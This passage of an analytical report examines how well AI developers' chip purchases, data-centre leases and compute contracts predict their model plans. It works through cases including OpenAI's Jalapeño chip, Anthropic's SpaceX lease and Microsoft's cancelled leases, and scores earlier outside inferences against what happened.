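The designers seem to have been unsure even about how people would use the models. Some companies use separate chips for reading prompts and generating answers, but OpenAI chose one chip for both. Suppose a provider has 100 chips, 60 specialised for prompts and 40 for answers, and each is 25% faster at its own job than a general chip. If prompts take 60% of the work, the specialised fleet handles 25% more traffic than 100 general chips. If the mix reverses, the chips for answers become a bottleneck:

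40 × 1.25 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 83

The fleet now handles 17% less traffic than general chips would, and many of the prompt chips are idle. Buying specialised inference hardware is therefore a bet on how customers will use models, and is weaker evidence of their architecture.

The best evidence for a closer fit comes from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI reports that Jalapeño's advantage grew on the company's frontier models, and suggests that the chip helps more with larger, more demanding work. A match between the chip and an unreleased model design could also explain the larger advantage. OpenAI published no figures for those models, so outsiders can't separate the two explanations.

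OpenAI has also given a hint about model size. At a conference in August, it estimated that the memory speed of 128 Jalapeño chips would allow at most 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second for one user. Together the chips can read about 2,000 terabytes per second, so the estimate implies reading 1 to 2 terabytes for each token. If each weight takes half a byte, that could be a model with 2 to 4 trillion weights. But some of the data could be cache, and OpenAI may have just picked a round number to illustrate the calculation. Even if this guess about size is correct, it shows only that OpenAI expects large models.

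### Anthropic's mix of chips

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. In July 2026 it agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD capacity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). Anthropic wrote its own software to assign work to the different chips, which Forlini quotes the company as saying took "years of significant investment to build". Anthropic's job advertisement *Engineering Manager, Accelerator Platform* describes a team that lets the rest of the company build "without thinking about which chip is underneath".

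This is strong evidence of hedging, but mainly against problems with suppliers. *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips* (Hsiao, 2026) also calls Anthropic's buying a hedging strategy, citing a $10 billion agreement with a seven-month-old start-up. But all four kinds of chip are built to multiply matrices, so owning all of them would be little protection if the best new architecture needed a different operation.

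Anthropic's mix of chips also gives it a reason to avoid unusual architectures. A design that ran well only on TPUs would leave the company's other chips with less useful work. Anthropic could still use such a design for one model, but the benefit would have to outweigh the loss of flexibility. This reason will weaken if the mix becomes less varied. 22V Research expects custom chips supplied by Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, to make up more than 70% of Anthropic's fleet by the end of the decade.

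OpenAI hedges too. Its finance chief, Friar (2026), writes in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* about "preserving credible choice" across suppliers and hardware. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* points to another reason for variety: business customers build their systems around a particular model, so OpenAI has to keep older models running while it introduces new ones.

Anthropic's plan to design its own chip looks more like a bet. The company confirmed in August that it would design the chip together with its future models. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) explains that an ordinary chip may have slightly more or less memory than a model needs, and that designing both together avoids the mismatch. Another job advertisement, Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Silicon*, says the company has decided to take "design authority"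 over the hardware. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026) reports that Anthropic's new recruit, Amir Salek, led the first seven generations of Google's TPU.

But in July Anthropic hadn't yet committed to a design, according to *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI took about 16 months from hiring its first chip designers to finishing the design, and expects to need another 13 to install the first chips. If Anthropic started in August 2026 and worked at the same speed, its chip would enter service around the beginning of 2029. Any computing capacity Anthropic adds before then will have to use other companies' chips to run Claude. The Next Web also reports that those chips will remain central to Anthropic's plans.

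### What real evidence would look like

Hardware would be good evidence of a new architecture if it had a feature that was expensive to build and that known models couldn't use well. Specialised circuits can be evidence of a workload. For example, Google's TPU v4 devotes about 5% of its area to circuits for looking up entries in enormous tables, an operation that recommender systems need far more than language models do. Anyone who saw those circuits could infer that Google expected to run recommender systems on the chip.

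For a new kind of language model, comparable evidence might be:

- circuits for an operation or number format that no published language model uses
- a balance of memory and arithmetic that would make transformers unusually slow or expensive
- a large order for chips that run existing models badly
- published code for an unfamiliar operation, written for a chip the developer is buying in quantity

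A small order is weak evidence of a bet on an architecture, because developers can afford to experiment. 鲍 reports that Anthropic's first order from Fractile, a British chip start-up, is worth about $250 million. That is 0.03% of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments, so the order could easily be a trial of new hardware or a way to gain another supplier.

No public case meets this standard. Jalapeño runs other companies' models well, and Anthropic hasn't published a chip design. The unusual network in Google's TPU 8i suits mixture-of-experts models, which were common long before Google announced the chip.

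A developer could still have a new architecture without ordering unusual hardware. Mixture-of-experts models spread on the same GPUs that developers had used for earlier designs, so an outsider who watched only the chip orders would have missed the change. A lack of unusual hardware is therefore fairly good evidence against an architecture that needs special chips, but almost no evidence against one that runs well on the chips developers already buy.

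## How have earlier readings of infrastructure turned out?

Outsiders have been inferring AI developers' plans from data centres and contracts for several years, and some of those inferences are now old enough to check. An observer has to estimate how much capacity there is, who will use it, what they will use it for, and what that implies about future models. Observers have usually estimated the capacity about right but made a mistake in one of the later steps.

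### Colossus 1

In 2024, xAI took 122 days to turn an old factory in Memphis into its first large cluster, Colossus 1, according to *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). xAI built the cluster to train its Grok models, so it was reasonable to count the site as training capacity for Grok. But in May 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX, leased the whole site to Anthropic.

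The seller's announcement, SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), describes more than 220,000 Nvidia H100, H200 and GB200 GPUs. According to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the site provides over 300 megawatts, and Anthropic would use it to "directly improve capacity for Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers". The same day, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding tool, Claude Code, for paying subscribers. It also stopped lowering Pro and Max users' limits at peak hours and raised the limits for programmers who use its Opus models in their own software.

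These changes took effect before Anthropic could have received all the new chips, which SpaceX delivered over May and June. Anthropic was evidently willing to let customers use more of its existing compute once it knew more was coming. Outsiders can't see what runs on the leased chips, but the higher limits fit the company's stated purpose.

Neither announcement gave a price. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the terms that the two companies later disclosed to investors.

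| Date of description | Capacity | Monthly payment | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2026 | Over 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 | Not given | Not given |
| 12 June 2026 | About 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and II | $1.25 billion | Early November 2026 |
| 26 October 2026 | Not given | About $3.1 billion at full capacity | April 2027 for one agreement, end of May for the other |

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the total for three years. Under the June terms, either side could end the deal by giving 90 days' notice after the first three months. Anthropic could therefore have left after about six months, having paid at most $7.5 billion, a sixth of the headline figure. Readers were right to discount the $45 billion because of this clause, but wrong if they inferred that Anthropic needed the chips only briefly. By October the ceiling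 on its spending had risen to $120.5 billion. The clause was better evidence that SpaceX wanted to keep its options open, since Elon Musk, who runs the company, had written in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's."

The price was a better guide to Anthropic's needs. If the 105,000 GPUs added by June were GB200s, the contract covered about 570,000 H100-equivalents at roughly $3 an hour each. Based on 2025 prices, adjusted for the rise since then, the expected rate would be about $1.90. A company that pays so much more for chips it can use immediately probably already has work for them.

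Accounts differ on why xAI gave up the site. In a post quoted in Willison (2026), *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Musk wrote that training had already moved to Colossus 2. A month later, Ludlow (2026), *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*, cited people familiar with the matter who said SpaceX had planned to train its best models across three campuses at once, but ran into delays connecting Colossus 1 to the other two, more than 10 miles away. They said an ageing network and a mix of chip generations made the problem worse. Old equipment or links with too little capacity are more likely causes than distance, which can't explain the delays alone because light crosses 10 miles of fibre in about 0.08 milliseconds.

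Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* mostly blames the supercomputer's inefficiency on its mix of chips. It cites an estimate by Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, of 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. In a training run, the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones. The article links this to reports that xAI achieved only 11% of its chips' peak speed, compared with 40% or more at Meta and Google.

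Waiting can account for only a small part of that gap. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so Mirae's mix comes to about 250,600 H100-equivalents. If every chip worked at the pace of an H100, the cluster would lose:

1 − 220,000 ÷ 250,600 ≈ 12%

That would reduce a utilisation of 40% to about 35%. Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at around 300,000 H100-equivalents, which would require about 52,000 GB200s. Even with that many, utilisation would fall only to 29%. If the 11% figure is correct, most of the loss must have come from something else, such as the network, the software or idle chips.

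Whatever the cause, the problem mattered less to Anthropic, because copies of a model that serve customers don't have to stay synchronized. An outsider who identified Colossus 1 as a training site in 2025 made no obvious mistake, since xAI's engineers planned to keep training there and then found that they couldn't do it well.

Many people's first reaction to the lease was also that xAI was giving up on its own Grok models. Willison called this a misconception the next day, because xAI was keeping the larger Colossus 2, but in June he added that Anthropic had rented part of that site too. Google also rented 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX, and Wccftech reported that the AI company Reflection was leasing capacity at Colossus 2 for $150 million a month. By November, compute rental was bringing in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic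 and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026), and Musk had sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine, which makes images and videos.

That share is plausible. At full rates, the leases to Anthropic, Google and Reflection bring in about $4.2 billion a month. In the third quarter, SpaceX earned about $3.2 billion a month from everyone except its largest customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic.

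The claim that xAI was abandoning Grok was premature in May, when SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II. The claim is harder to dismiss now, but the leases alone aren't enough to confirm it, because renting out chips at a high price also makes sense for a company that is still catching up.

### A bigger fleet and a smaller training run

Observers can know who will use a cluster, and roughly what for, and still misjudge the next model. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Observers had reason to expect a larger run. Each whole-numbered GPT model before GPT-5 had taken about 100 times as much training compute as its predecessor, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), and OpenAI was adding chips quickly.

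Epoch AI attributes the change to better post-training, the work that developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. Until late 2024, they typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New methods, mostly based on reinforcement learning, then allowed a model to reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers:

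- Older method: $200 million of pre-training + $2 million of post-training = $202 million
- Newer method: $20 million of pre-training + $2 million of post-training = $22 million

The real figures were probably higher, since the mid-range estimate for GPT-4.5's final run is about $390 million. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 to get a better model than either. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, data and compute for the necessary experiments, because tests on a larger model take longer and cost more. OpenAI also faced pressure from rivals, and Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding.

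OpenAI's total R&D compute still rose. In the article, Epoch AI expected the company's spending on it to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and later estimated the 2025 figure at about $8 billion. Even if GPT-5's final training run had cost as much as GPT-4.5's, it would have accounted for less than 5% of the 2025 spending.

Observers correctly expected more chips to mean more research, but they mistakenly inferred the size of a single training run from total compute. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, so the company could make its flagship run smaller while its research budget grew.

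Epoch AI also forecast that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. It argued mainly that developers had been able to expand post-training without adding much to total training compute only because post-training started so small. By one estimate, they could multiply it by ten every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute reaches 10% after four months and 100% after eight. At that point, tripling post-training doubles total training compute. Epoch AI acknowledged that shortages of good data and of suitable tasks for reinforcement learning might slow this growth.

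OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models but doesn't publish their training compute, and Epoch AI has little data on closed frontier models released after early 2025. The forecast therefore hasn't been confirmed, though it probably came true. Training GPT-4.5 took about 63,000 H100s for 122 days, or 7.7 million chip-days. A twentieth of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could match that in about 88 days at the same utilisation. But growing capacity had also made a larger GPT-5 look likely.

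Researchers also disagree about what counts toward a model's compute total, which makes the comparison less clear. For example, if OpenAI used a very large model to write training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's total could reasonably include some of the larger one's compute.

### Abilene

Epoch AI expected larger training runs partly because of new clusters such as OpenAI's Stargate Abilene campus. The expectation proved right in this case, since OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-5.5 there. The campus suited such a run because it was very large and full of new, closely linked chips.

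Observers who described Abilene as a training site were right about one of its uses, but this was an easy test. OpenAI had said in July 2025 that it was running early training and inference work there, so they didn't have to infer the use from the buildings. We also can't tell from the GPT-5.5 announcement how much of the campus the training run occupied or what the rest was doing.

### The split in AI 2027

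The compute forecast published in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI comes to automate AI research, directly predicted how a leading company would divide its compute. In the forecast, research experiments and generating training data together take up 55%.

No developer publishes those two categories. The closest comparison is with all R&D compute other than final training runs.

| | Share of all compute |
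|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: experiments and training data | 55% |
| OpenAI, 2024: R&D other than final runs | about 67% |
| OpenAI, 2025, if final runs again took a tenth of R&D | about 45% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026, if R&D took two-thirds and final runs took 10 to 25% of that | 50 to 60% |

The forecast falls in the middle of these figures, which makes it look sensible but doesn't confirm it. The measured figures are shares of spending, and they include unreleased models and other work that the forecast may have counted separately. The forecast, which runs to the end of 2027, also describes a company well on its way to automating research, so a company in 2025 or 2026 could match it by coincidence.

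OpenAI's share moved from above the forecast to below it within a year, mainly because its spending on customers more than quadrupled. A fixed estimate of 55% would have been too low for 2024 and too high for 2025.

### Anthropic's caution and its shortage

Anthropic spent a little over 40% as much on cloud compute as OpenAI in both 2024 and 2025. Investors saw this as discipline, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, encouraged that view by warning about buying too much. According to Axios, he has signalled that he would rather lose customers for a while than overbuy compute.

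In spring 2026, Anthropic's servers couldn't keep up with demand. Paying customers ran into usage limits and outages, and Amodei risked losing some of them. At a conference that May, he said Anthropic had planned to grow about tenfold during the year but was growing at a pace that would make it 80 times as big, according to a New York Times report quoted in Parekh's *AI*.

The 80-fold figure seems to extrapolate one exceptional quarter to a full year, since tripling every quarter gives 3⁴ = 81-fold annual growth. Anthropic didn't keep up that pace. The table compares its annualised revenue with steady tenfold growth from the end of 2025. The May and August revenue figures are the surrounding quarter's revenue multiplied by four.

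| Date | Steady tenfold growth | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | $9 billion |
| End of March 2026 | $16 billion | $30 billion |
| Mid-May 2026 | $21 billion | $46 billion |
| Mid-August 2026 | $38 billion | $68 billion |
| End of 2026 | $90 billion | About $100 billion, if growth continues at the third quarter's pace |

The last figure assumes that quarterly revenue rises by another $5.4 billion, the increase that Cape Fear Advisors calculate for the third quarter. If it does, Anthropic's plan for the whole year will have been nearly right, but demand came months early. For much of the year, demand was about twice what steady growth would have produced, and data centres due in December could not serve customers in April. The plan may still have been too low, because usage limits probably held back some revenue.

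Anthropic then signed $517 billion of compute deals in 11 months, by The Information's count. The publication also reports that demand for Claude Code and Cowork, a similar tool for office work, surprised the company.

The unexpected surge in demand explains Anthropic's hurry to get compute better than it explains how much compute it sought. Two of the deals that Anthropic listed in May, the $50 billion infrastructure plan and $30 billion of Microsoft capacity, date from November 2025, before the surge. Of the capacity on that list with a stated date, only Colossus 1 and nearly a gigawatt from Amazon were due in 2026. Google's 5 gigawatts would begin to arrive in 2027. Contracts like that would have been of little use for ending the spring shortage, so Anthropic was also preparing for much higher demand, more research, or both.

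Buying late cost Anthropic more, because short-term compute is expensive. If compute and infrastructure had taken the same share of revenue in the third quarter as in the second, Anthropic would have spent about $1.7 billion less on them. That is an upper estimate of the extra cost of buying late, since some of the additional compute may have gone to research. Nobody can say how much Anthropic saved by ordering less in 2025, because that depends on how likely weaker demand seemed at the time.

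Observers who called Anthropic cautious in 2025 described its behaviour fairly well. Anyone who expected its commitments to stay modest wrongly assumed that the size of its orders was fixed. A cautious buyer whose revenue grows more than sevenfold will place much larger orders without becoming less cautious.

### Microsoft's dropped leases

In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled data-centre leases for a couple of hundred megawatts. A month later, they said Microsoft had abandoned about 2 gigawatts of projects in the United States and Europe over the previous six months, slightly more than OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. Many commentators took the news as a sign that Microsoft expected weaker demand for AI, or that the industry had begun to build too much.

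Microsoft's spending rose instead. The company had said it would invest more than $80 billion in the financial year to June 2025, and it spent about $88 billion, up from $56 billion the year before. In the second half of 2025 it spent another $72 billion, about 70% more than in the same months of 2024. By October 2026, it was renting GPU capacity from other companies and waiting for some of it to arrive.

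TD Cowen's explanation held up much better than the popular one. Its analysts thought Microsoft had decided not to host some of OpenAI's additional training, and they reported that Google and Meta had taken over part of the capacity Microsoft abandoned. OpenAI later signed its roughly $300 billion contract with Oracle, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute. Microsoft was withdrawing from part of one customer's business while expanding elsewhere.

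The commentators described the facts accurately but mistakenly treated a few cancelled leases as representative of everything Microsoft was doing. A company with hundreds of projects may drop some because it has found better sites or changed its designs, and outsiders hear about a cancellation long before they see the company's total spending.

Observers could easily make the same mistake about Anthropic in 2027. The company told investors in October 2026 that it will replace expensive short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own sites open. Cape Fear Advisors expects it to end the SpaceX agreements first, and Anthropic can give notice on one of them from January. Some observers would probably see that as a fall in demand for Claude rather than as part of this plan.

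### The cases by outcome

| Case | What observers expected or concluded | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | OpenAI would train frontier models there | It trained GPT-5.5 there | Correct |
| Anthropic's small commitments in 2025 | The company was cautious | Shortages, then up to $517 billion of deals | Correct for 2025, poor as a forecast |
| Microsoft's dropped leases | Microsoft was retreating from AI | Its spending rose sharply | Wrong, though TD Cowen's narrower explanation held up |
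| OpenAI's growing clusters | GPT-5 would be the largest run yet | It used less than GPT-4.5, while total R&D compute rose | Wrong |
| Colossus 1 as built | xAI would use it to train Grok | xAI leased it to Anthropic | Correct at first, then wrong |
| Colossus 1 as leased | xAI was giving up on Grok | xAI kept training Grok but rented out more capacity | Premature, still open |
| Forecast for GPT-6 | It would use more training compute than GPT-4.5 | OpenAI has published no figure | Open, probably correct |
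| *AI 2027*'s split | 55% for experiments and training data | Rough estimates from 45 to 67% | Open |

These cases are not a random sample, so the table can't show how often such inferences succeed. Correct readings are probably under-represented, because journalists write about reversals and rarely cover a data centre that its owner uses as expected. But many mistakes may never come to light, because developers seldom reveal what a site was doing.

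The cases also overlap. Anthropic's shortage was a large part of the reason for the Colossus lease, so the two cases count for little more than one. The GPT-6 and *AI 2027* forecasts will be fairer tests than most of the others because they include numbers or a clear comparison written down before anyone knew the answer. Scoring them will require OpenAI or another developer to publish more than it does now.
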